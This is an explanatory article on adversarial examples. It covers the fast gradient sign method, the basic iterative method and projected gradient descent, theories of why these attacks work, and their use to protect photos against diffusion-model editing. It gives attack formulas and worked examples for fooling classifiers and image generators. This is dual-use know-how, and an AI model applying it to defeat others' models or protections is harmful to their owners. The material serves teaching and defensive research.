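# From adversarial examples to image protection: the fast gradient sign method, physical-world tests and projected gradient descent

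## Adversarial examples and image generators: the basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small change computed to make a machine-learning model handle it wrongly. Researchers first studied such images as a weakness of classifiers, the programs that assign a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. People can now also use the technique to alter their photographs or artwork so that text-driven image generators edit or imitate these pictures badly.

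In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) played the part of someone who downloads a photograph of two men watching a tennis match, has a generator repaint everything except the two heads, and asks for two men at a wedding. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available generator, produced a believable wedding picture. The researchers then repeated the edit on a copy whose color values they had shifted by at most 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, a change they judged too small to notice. They kept the same prompt and the same random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices), so an unlucky draw could not explain a bad result. This edit was visibly fake. Random noise of the same strength did not protect the photographs, and the edits looked almost the same as edits of the untouched versions. The protection therefore depends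 on the pattern of the change, which has to be computed using the model.

### From pixels to gradients

A computer stores a color photograph as a list of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers. Software usually divides them by 255 before a neural network processes them, which is why a change of 16 steps appears in papers as 16/255.

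A classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns a probability for each possible label. The network's weights, often millions of them, determine f. To set the weights, developers use a loss, a single number that is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it doesn't. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the probability is 90 percent and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent.

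The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that someone might adjust. During training, the developer keeps the pictures fixed, computes slopes with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little downhill. Someone making an adversarial example keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes with respect to the pixels instead. If the slope for one red value is 0.003 per step, raising that value by one step raises the loss by roughly 0.003. That is a small change, but there are hundreds of thousands of values, and many small changes in the right directions add up. Backpropagation, the procedure that works backward through the layers to find the slopes for training, can find the pixel slopes just as easily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their fast gradient sign method on a single computation of these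 pixel slopes.

### The budget and the eye

Subtract the original image from the altered one and what remains is the perturbation, δ. It has one entry per color value, positive where the value went up and negative where it went down. The budget, ε, limits its size, and for that one needs a norm, a rule that turns the whole list δ into one number. Most of the work on image protection uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest single change, whatever its sign:

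‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 16/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The L∞ norm does not depend on how many values change, so it is 16 whether one value changes by 16 steps or all 786,432 do. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 16 in the first case and about 14,200 in the second. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the "L0 norm" is the number of changed values.

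None of these norms measures how visible a change is. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people hardly notice even though it changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot.

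Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants increased a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a cat, the median person noticed a change to a patch of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 steps, but needed only 12 steps for a patch of 101 by 101 pixels. The 16 steps of the tennis photograph fall between the two. Position also mattered. When the researchers changed 288 red values, people needed 62 steps if the values were scattered at random and 37 if they were around the cat's eyes. This second result is more damaging to pixel p-norms, because the two changes have the same size under every such norm at the same number of steps, so none of these norms can match what people notice.

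The participants could flip back to the original, which someone scrolling past a posted photograph can't do, so everyday thresholds are probably higher. But a limit such as 8/255 or 16/255 is a convention and doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible. Sen and colleagues also reviewed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in attacks, about half of them only because earlier papers had. The L∞ norm is at least easy to enforce, because a program only has to clip each value to its allowed range.

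### The 2013 discovery

In the survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) credit Battista Biggio's group with the first gradient-based attacks, against simpler classifiers and a neural network, though people could easily spot the altered digits. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the present field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which they found changes that people could hardly see and gave adversarial examples their name.

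Their method began with a picture x and a wrong label l, chosen in advance. They then looked for a small δ that minimizes

c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, l)

while every pixel stays within its valid range. The constant c sets the price of a large change against the benefit of reaching the wrong label. For the minimization they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and they wrapped it in a search over c. One adversarial image therefore took a series of optimizations, each with many gradient computations of its own. Goodfellow and colleagues later gave this expense as one reason why early experiments with training on such images had not gone far.

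The search succeeded on every sample and every network that Szegedy's team tried. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labeled a whole set of altered images "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255. On handwritten digits, computed distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51 percent of the digits correctly classified, even though it made them hardly readable.

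The team then tested whether images computed against one digit classifier would also fool others, an effect called transfer. The second network misclassified between 2 and 87 percent of the images, depending on the pair of networks. The effect also partly carried over to networks that the team had trained on entirely different examples.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

The ostrich search was a targeted attack, one that aims at a particular wrong output. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. In symbols, with the budget as the constraint in both cases:

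targeted: choose δ to minimize loss(x + δ, y_target)

untargeted: choose δ to maximize loss(x + δ, y)

In face recognition, a targeted attack makes the system identify someone as a specific other person, while an untargeted attack only keeps the system from recognizing them. Yuan and colleagues describe untargeted attacks as easier because there are more ways to succeed.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters at least as much. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send inputs and collect outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Since pixel slopes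 depend on the weights, an attacker without them needs another method. A common one is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a different network whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers to the target.

NIST also separates attacks by when they take effect. Evasion happens at test time, when an altered image makes a trained model fail on that image. Poisoning happens at training time, when altered data enter the training set and change the model. Adversarial examples in the classic sense are test-time attacks, but both kinds apply to image generators.

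### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a smaller array called the latent, and a decoder D, which turns a latent back into an image:

z₀ = E(x)

x̃ = D(z₀)

A 512 by 512 image typically becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, according to *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025). Rombach and colleagues wanted the compression because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people don't perceive, and a model that works directly on pixels uses a great deal of computation on it. The tennis photograph suggests that an invisible perturbation can survive this compression, since the encoder learned to compress ordinary images and not patterns optimized against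 its weights.

The generating happens in the compressed space. Training starts from a real latent z₀ and blends it with random noise η, more of it at each later step t, up to a last step T. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) gives the blend in one line, here for latents:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

(Papers usually write the noise as ε, which is also the sign for the budget.) The number ᾱₜ comes from a fixed schedule that runs from nearly 1 down to nearly 0. Where it equals 0.25, for example, the blend is 0.5 parts latent and about 0.87 parts noise. A neural network receives zₜ, the step t and the text prompt p in numerical form, and predicts the noise. Its error is the denoising loss:

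L_denoise = average over t and η of ‖η − η̂(zₜ, t, p)‖²

where η̂ is the prediction. This simple form goes back to Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, who in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) dropped the weighting that the underlying theory prescribes, so that the network would concentrate on the harder, noisier steps. The average matters for anyone who wants to attack the loss. A single evaluation uses one random step and one random draw of noise, so its gradient is only a sample of the gradient that counts.

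To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise z_T. Guided by the prompt, it removes predicted noise step by step, then passes the result through D.

### Editing a picture and training on it

Editing uses nearly the same process, but the generator starts from a noised version of an existing photograph's latent instead of pure noise, so the result keeps some of the original. A mask can hold chosen regions fixed, as with the two heads in the tennis picture. Editing does not change the weights, so a perturbation meant to spoil the edit acts at test time, first on the encoder.

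Personalization adapts the generator to a person, an object or a style. The user usually continues the training on a few pictures, adjusting the weights to reduce the denoising loss on them, and can then request the same subject in any setting. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, note that a few public selfies are enough to place someone in a scene where they never were. Here the perturbation is part of the training data. It must have a lasting effect on a model whose weights are still changing, and which will later generate pictures from noise without a protected photograph as input.

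The boundary between personalization and editing is not sharp. Some newer tools extract an identity from reference photographs without changing the model's weights. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective methods, sorts the field by whether training takes place. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) likewise treats defenses against editing as a separate line of work. A perturbation designed to prevent one use can still have some effect on the other. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its perturbations, designed against personalization, also disrupted a common editing method, though only in a preliminary test.

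### The reversal of roles

In the classifier literature, the person who computes δ is the attacker, and the model needs defending. With generators, that person may instead be the photograph's owner, who adds a protective perturbation before posting the image in case an unauthorized user runs the model on it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an inversion of the objective, because the model's failure now protects the image instead of causing harm. The mathematics hardly changes, since there is still an image, a budget, a fixed network and a gradient with respect to the pixels.

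The protector is in a worse position than the attacker, though. An attacker who faces a fixed classifier can try again after a failure, but a protector publishes the image once, and the unauthorized user can then compress it, resize it, process it to remove the perturbation, or wait for a newer generator.

A white-box attack is the worst case for someone defending a classifier, so surviving one is strong evidence of safety. White-box access is the easier case when protecting a photograph, because its owner rarely knows which generator someone will use on it, let alone the generator's weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat black-box protection as the more demanding standard. The tennis photograph does not meet that standard, since Salman's team computed the perturbation on the same model that then failed.

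Failure is also harder to define for image editing than for classification. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but an edited picture can be slightly worse, or differ from the edit of the clean photograph and be just as usable. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that protective perturbations can make the edited picture follow the prompt more closely, the opposite of what the protector intends.

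## The fast gradient sign method: one step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search used by Szegedy's team with one gradient computation and one addition. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an untargeted white-box attack that raises or lowers every color value by the same amount, ε.

### The derivation

The attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget. For a deep network this is a hard problem, because the loss is a complicated function of the pixels. FGSM solves an easier one, in which a straight-line approximation at the original picture stands in for the loss. Write g for the list of pixel slopes at x. For a small δ,

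loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. The L∞ limit allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are, so the attacker can settle each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. In one line:

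δ = ε · sign(g)

The approximate loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the L1 norm of the gradient.

If three color values have slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1 and the budget is 8/255, FGSM changes them by +8, −8 and +8 on the 0–255 scale. The second value barely affects the loss, but it changes as much as the others because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately. Under an L2 limit, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, and most of the change would go to the first value. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the change with the L∞ norm. In practice, programs also clip the result to keep every value between 0 and 255.

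### One model for which the method is exact

Logistic regression is a classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. It computes a linear score, w·x + b, from one weight per pixel and a constant, and converts the score into a probability. Its loss is

loss(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The pixels affect this loss only through the score, and the loss rises whenever y times the score falls. Since the score is itself a straight-line function of the pixels, nothing in the derivation is an approximation any more. The perturbation −ε · y · sign(w) is the most damaging one in the whole budget. It lowers y times the score by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss has a closed form:

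log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the original digits and 99 percent of the altered ones, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a deep network, the slopes change as the picture changes. Many networks consist of units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible pictures divides into many regions, each with its own fixed slopes. FGSM uses the slopes at the original picture to choose a step that may end many regions away.

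### Many small changes add up

Consider a linear score on a color picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 786,432 values. Let every weight have a magnitude of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score moves by

0.0314 × 0.001 × 786,432 ≈ 24.7

If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of values:

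0.0314 × 0.001 × √786,432 ≈ 0.028

The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the aligned one is almost 900 times as effective. If the score is the input to a logistic regression, the aligned perturbation's shift of 24.7 turns a probability of 99.99 percent into less than one in a million, while the other's shift of 0.028 turns 50 percent into only 50.7 percent. This explains why random noise did not protect the tennis photograph, if a generator's encoder resembles a linear function in this respect.

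With the same weights and budget, a 28 by 28 grayscale image gives an aligned shift of only 0.025. In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of values in the image. The shift grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for most of their MNIST experiments. That is about 64 steps out of 255, eight times the budget in the calculation above, and the change is easy to see. They justified it by noting that the pixels of a digit are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. A shallow softmax classifier, which converts one layer of linear scores into probabilities, mislabeled 99.9 percent of these images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, mislabeled 89.4 percent, with an average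 confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers. The attack caused more errors in the softmax classifier, for which the straight-line approximation is more accurate.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 percent of the perturbed images at ε = 0.1. This ε does not convert directly into steps out of 255 because the images had been rescaled. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a much smaller perturbation changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to a picture. Its ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

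A cheap attack also made it practical to train on adversarial examples. The team gave the original picture and its FGSM version equal weight in the loss:

0.5 · loss(x, y) + 0.5 · loss(x + ε · sign(g), y)

They computed g again at every training step, so the adversarial examples always matched the current weights. They also enlarged the maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Its error on unaltered digits averaged 0.782 percent over five runs, against 1.14 percent for the large network without this training, so the method did no harm to ordinary accuracy here. To find out whether any disturbance of that size would do, they trained control networks on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues report these results on FGSM images with ε = 0.25:

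| Training | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With random noise of +ε or −ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With uniform random noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| With FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on random noise barely helped, probably because a random perturbation rarely lines up with the weights in a linear score, so noisy pictures are almost never difficult for the network. The 17.9 percent figure measures resistance only to the single-step attack used in training, and an attack with many smaller steps is a harder test. The network was also still confident in its remaining mistakes.

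### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are too linear, and they offered FGSM's success as evidence. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and Szegedy's team had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets spread densely through the space of images.

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit format discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. But a linear score adds up the effects of the changes to every pixel, so with enough pixels, tiny changes can shift it a lot. The next step is the hypothesis that deep networks behave much like linear functions around ordinary pictures. Developers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easy to optimize, and they tune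 the more curved sigmoid units to stay in their straighter range. If this hypothesis is right, the perturbation that works best against a linear model should also work against deep networks, and FGSM does.

The theory also accounts for transfer, which is hard to explain with pockets. If the direction of the perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, then any change that roughly lines up with the gradient will work, and networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share their weak directions. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with images computed against the maxout network. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they picked the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near particular points, matched the maxout network's wrong digit on 54.3 percent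 of the images both got wrong. That is still far more than chance, though some of the agreement may reflect that certain digits look alike. The team claimed only that linear behavior explains a significant part of the shared mistakes.

### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument that pictures with more pixels are easier to attack. The effect of an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score of the unaltered picture, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two therefore stays constant, and a larger picture is no easier to attack.

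That proviso matters because the weights of a trained classifier are related to the picture. A pattern of weights that responds to the stroke of a 7 covers proportionally more pixels when the 7 is larger, so the clean score can grow too. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, the clean score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the aligned perturbation would overtake it.

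Their experiment supports their claim in this case. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s, and looked for the perturbation size that made the classifier get 99 percent of the test digits wrong. In the L2 norm, that size was 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

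They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity and many pixels are not enough to produce them. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is either entirely black or entirely white. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weighs the right half evenly. Following its gradient from a black picture toward the other class turns the right half gray and then white, so the label changes only when the picture really has changed.

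Tanay and Griffin instead explained adversarial examples by the position of the boundary between two classes. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so they lie roughly on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly where it cuts through the sheet, yet tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet everywhere. A tiny step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy. In one worked case, the variance of the data in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of just 0.2 percent of the pictures. Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest tilts to overfitting, which means fitting chance features of the training set.

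Experiments on deep networks have since given the dimension argument some support. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) prepared three collections of pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. The mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90 percent of its pictures tended to fall as the resolution rose. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MNIST experiment, because Tanay and Griffin tested linear classifiers on digits enlarged by interpolation, which adds pixels without detail, while the later team shrank large pictures. But the 2026 result doesn't establish the linear explanation, since the team leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks causes the trend.

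### Measuring how straight the path is

The claim that networks are nearly linear around ordinary pictures can be tested separately. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point on the straight line between two pictures where a piecewise linear network changes its slopes. They applied it to the line from a picture to its FGSM version. This line crossed many linear regions, whereas it would stay inside one if the linear explanation held in its strict form. It also crossed more regions than a random line of the same length, by a median factor of 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks on one of their two image collections. The spread was wide, and for about a quarter of the lines the FGSM direction crossed no more regions than the random one.

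Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that crossing many regions would not matter if neighboring regions had nearly the same slopes. They therefore compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250 percent. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer regions along the same kind of line. These networks are more linear and less vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

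FGSM can still work on such a path because it uses only the sign of each slope, and a slope that grows by 250 percent, from 1 to 3.5, keeps the same sign. The attack only needs enough signs to stay correct for the loss to rise past the point where the label changes. Its high success rates are therefore not strong evidence that the loss follows a straight line, even though that idea suggested the attack. The calculation with 786,432 values still explains why a computed pattern is so much stronger than noise of the same size, but it doesn't explain why trained networks are sensitive to these particular patterns.

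### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. For a picture x with label y, either 1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each picture. Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn both kinds.

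To test the idea, the team took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a new label at random, and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign that label. They then stored the perturbed picture under the new label, so a dog with an invisible perturbation toward "cat" became a training example for "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data.

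Random relabeling might still leave a little information about visible shapes in the new labels. In a second version, all pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of the clean test pictures correctly.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial perturbations exploit only the accidents of one network, because those accidents would not help a second network recognize real dogs and cats. It also limits Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation, because at least some of the fragile directions carry information that holds for new pictures. It explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabeled collection,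 and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that collection.

They did not claim to have found the only cause. They cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no such features, so a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

Newer work links adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small linear networks to report which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum. When the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were groups, the network had to represent the groups along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An attacker could then change the network's answer without changing which sum was largest. When the middle layer had one dimension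 per group, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Both kinds of network are linear, so in this setting the overlap explains the difference in vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes, from toy models and the image classifier ResNet18, that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

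Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They add that the linear explanation does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps do better than FGSM. If the loss were linear, its gradient would be the same after every step, and recomputing it would give the same perturbation that FGSM finds with one gradient.

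## Many small steps: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

Because the loss of a deep network is not linear, an attacker can do better by recomputing the gradient after each small step. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this by applying FGSM many times with a small step and keeping the total change within the budget. They named the attack the basic iterative method (BIM), and other papers call it iterative FGSM.

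### The basic iterative method

The attack starts from the original picture, x₀ = x. Write gₖ for the pixel slopes at the current picture xₖ, and α for the step size. Each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

The clipping works on one color value at a time. If v is the original value and v′ the value after the step, then

Clip(v′) = min(255, v + ε, max(0, v − ε, v′))

The inner maximum raises values that are too low, and the outer minimum lowers values that are too high. With ε = 16, a value that started at 250 stays between 234 and 255.

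Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the values reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. At ε = 16, reaching the edge takes 16 steps, which leaves four spare. A value that moves the wrong way for two steps can therefore still reach the opposite edge.

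The team compared the attacks on all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using the classifier Inception v3. FGSM halved the share of correct first guesses even at the smallest values of ε. Raising ε hardly strengthened the attack until it passed 32, and by then the noise was starting to make the pictures hard for people to recognize. BIM fooled the classifier more often at every ε below 48 and left the pictures recognizable, but it stopped improving at larger values.

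Many of these errors were uninteresting, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The team therefore added a targeted version. It looks up the class that the network considers least likely for the original picture, y_LL, and steps downhill on the loss for that label:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(slopes of loss(xₖ, y_LL)))

A dog might now become an airplane. This least-likely-class method destroyed the correct classification of most pictures even at fairly small budgets.

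The value of repeated steps is clearest when the attack targets a class the model considers unlikely. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran each attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, searching for the smallest ε that worked. When the target was the least likely class, FGSM failed on every picture at any ε, while the iterative version succeeded on 98 percent of them.

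### An example with two pixels

Take a picture with two pixel values, a budget of 1, and the loss

loss = δ₁ + 0.1·δ₂ − δ₁·δ₂

The slope for δ₁ is 1 − δ₂ and the slope for δ₂ is 0.1 − δ₁. At the original picture, where both changes are zero, the slopes are 1 and 0.1. Both are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The straight-line approximation gives a loss of 1.1 there, but the true loss is 0.1 because the product term cancels almost all of the gain.

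With steps of 0.25, BIM proceeds as follows:

| Step | Slopes before the step | After the signed step | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.15) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.91 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.65) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.45 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.9) | (1.25, −0.75) | (1, −0.75) | 1.68 |
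| 6 | (1.75, −0.9) | (1.25, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.90 |

The second slope changes sign as soon as δ₁ passes 0.1, which happens during the first step, so from the second step on δ₂ moves down instead of up. The clipping acts only in steps 5 and 6, where it stops δ₁ at 1 while δ₂ continues to fall. The attack ends at (1, −1), which has the highest loss in the whole square. (The loss is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum lies at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.1, 0.1 and −2.1.)

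The steps don't have to be small in this case. Three steps of size 1 are enough: the first ends at (1, 1), the second at (1, 0) and the third at (1, −1). The gain over FGSM comes from recomputing the slopes between steps.

### Projected gradient descent and the random start

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognized BIM as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimization under constraints. Their version begins at a random picture within the budget, for example by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every color value. It then repeats

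xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

where Π, the projection, replaces any picture outside the allowed set with the nearest allowed one. The name refers to descent because the method normally minimizes a function, and raising the loss is the same as minimizing its negative.

Textbook gradient descent uses the gradient itself, multiplied by a step size. Mądry's team used the sign instead to make the step size easier to choose. Slopes can differ by orders of magnitude between pictures and networks, so a step size that suits one picture may do nothing on another. With the sign, α = 2/255 changes each pixel value by 2 on the 0–255 scale wherever its slope isn't zero.

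Papers use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) treat the two as one method in *Walking on the Edge*, while *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses "PGD" only for the version with a random start.

The random start can help or hurt a single run. In the two-pixel example, a run from (−0.5, −0.5) passes through (0, 0) and then follows the steps in the table to a loss of 1.9. A run from (−0.5, 0.5) moves to (−0.25, 0.75) and then to (0, 1), where it stays because the slope for the first pixel is zero and the slope for the second points out of the square. The loss there is only 0.1. Careful users therefore run PGD from several random points and keep the best result.

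On real networks, even one run of PGD lowers accuracy far more than FGSM does. With a budget of 8/255, Mądry's team attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 32.7 percent, seven PGD steps to 4.1 percent and twenty steps to 3.5 percent.

### Why clipping is a projection

The projection of a picture u is the allowed picture v that minimizes the squared distance

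(v₁ − u₁)² + (v₂ − u₂)² + … + (vₙ − uₙ)²

Under the L∞ norm, the allowed pictures form a box with a separate interval for each value, so a program can minimize each term of the sum separately, just as FGSM sets each change separately. The nearest point of an interval is the value itself if it lies inside, or otherwise the end it has overshot. Clipping finds that point for every value, so it is an exact projection. It remains exact with the limits 0 and 255, because they only shorten some of the intervals and the set is still a box.

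Under the L2 norm, the allowed changes form a ball, and the values share one budget. The nearest point of a ball lies on the straight line to its center, so the projection shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion:

if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, replace δ with δ · ε/‖δ‖₂

Suppose a step produces the perturbation (1.25, −0.75) and the budget is 1. The L∞ projection changes only the first value and gives (1, −0.75). The perturbation's L2 norm is about 1.46, so the L2 projection divides both values by 1.46 and gives about (0.86, −0.51). Programs then clip the picture to the valid pixel range as a separate operation. The result stays within both the budget and the pixel range, because clipping only moves values back toward the original, but it isn't always the nearest such picture to the one the step produced.

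### Three parts that can vary

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write PGD for any function f and any set S of allowed images:

xₖ₊₁ = P_S(xₖ + ηₖ · ∇f(xₖ))

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, ηₖ is the step size in round k, and P_S is the projection onto S. The sign version replaces the gradient with its sign. This suggests defining the whole family by three parts: an objective, a step based on its gradient, and a projection onto the images that the budget allows. FGSM is the case with one step, and most later variants change only one of the three parts.

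Momentum changes the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total of past gradients,

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ/‖gₖ‖₁

and move along the sign of m instead of the sign of the latest gradient. With μ = 0, the method is BIM again. They wanted perturbations that transfer, since BIM tends to fit its surrogate model too closely. On Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations, FGSM succeeded on 72.3 percent of the pictures and both iterative attacks on all of them. When they showed the same pictures to a different network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2 percent, BIM on only 22.8 percent and the momentum version on 48.8 percent. More steps had made the attack stronger on the surrogate and weaker elsewhere, and momentum removed most of that conflict.

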